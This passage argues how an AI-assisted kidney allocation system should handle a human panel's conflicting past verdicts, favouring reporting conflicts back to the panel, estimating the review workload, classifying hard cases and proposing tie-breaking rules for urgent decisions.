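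Someone who wants like cases treated alike should look at how the panel explains its conflicting judgments. If members usually name a factor that also governs later cases, their exceptions make the policy more precise. If they name a new factor for every conflict and never use it again, almost no two cases count as alike, and requiring the system to fit past decisions constrains it very little.

Reporting leaves the decision with the people who have authority to make it. A judge can follow a precedent and still report disagreement with it. In the conversation with Rapoport, Norton describes applying binding law that leads to a bad result, explaining the objection in a footnote, and perhaps urging the higher court to reconsider. A kidney system could follow the panel's earlier decision and attach a note that two members now doubt it. Keswani and colleagues' interviewees would probably approve,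 since 17 of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously in kidney allocation, with substantial human oversight.

The drawback is the time it takes. If a system handles 500 close pairs a year and refers 18% of them to a panel of 11, with ten minutes' discussion of each, the members will spend 165 hours a year on referrals. They can save most of that time by ruling once on each kind of conflict, such as success and failure wordings, and keeping individual review for cases that such rulings can't settle. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) reprints an abstract that identifies three such kinds of legal case, all of which have equivalents in kidney allocation:

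- Novelty: a new treatment lets some patients wait safely for years, which the panel has never considered.
- Imprecision: the panel gives weight to dependents, but nobody knows whether an adult brother is one.
- Incommensurability: the panel has to weigh extra years of life against fairness to someone who has waited longer, with no common unit for the two.

Review can also change the members' views, which someone who thinks errors should be removed will often welcome. Norton recalls often expecting to rule one way and then ruling the other after hearing the evidence. But members may also defer to the software, since people tend to trust automated tools too much, as Dentella and colleagues note. The system should therefore show members the panel's conflicting verdicts and withhold any recommendation until they have answered.

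The case for reporting would weaken if review did not make verdicts more stable. Builders could test this by sending some conflicts back to the panel twice, several months apart. If the reviewed verdicts changed as often as the original ones, the extra hours would have produced little except a record of the disagreement. Some decisions also can't wait for a meeting, such as who receives a donated kidney, which does not keep for long. For those, the panel should choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the wording of a form or a builder's preference.
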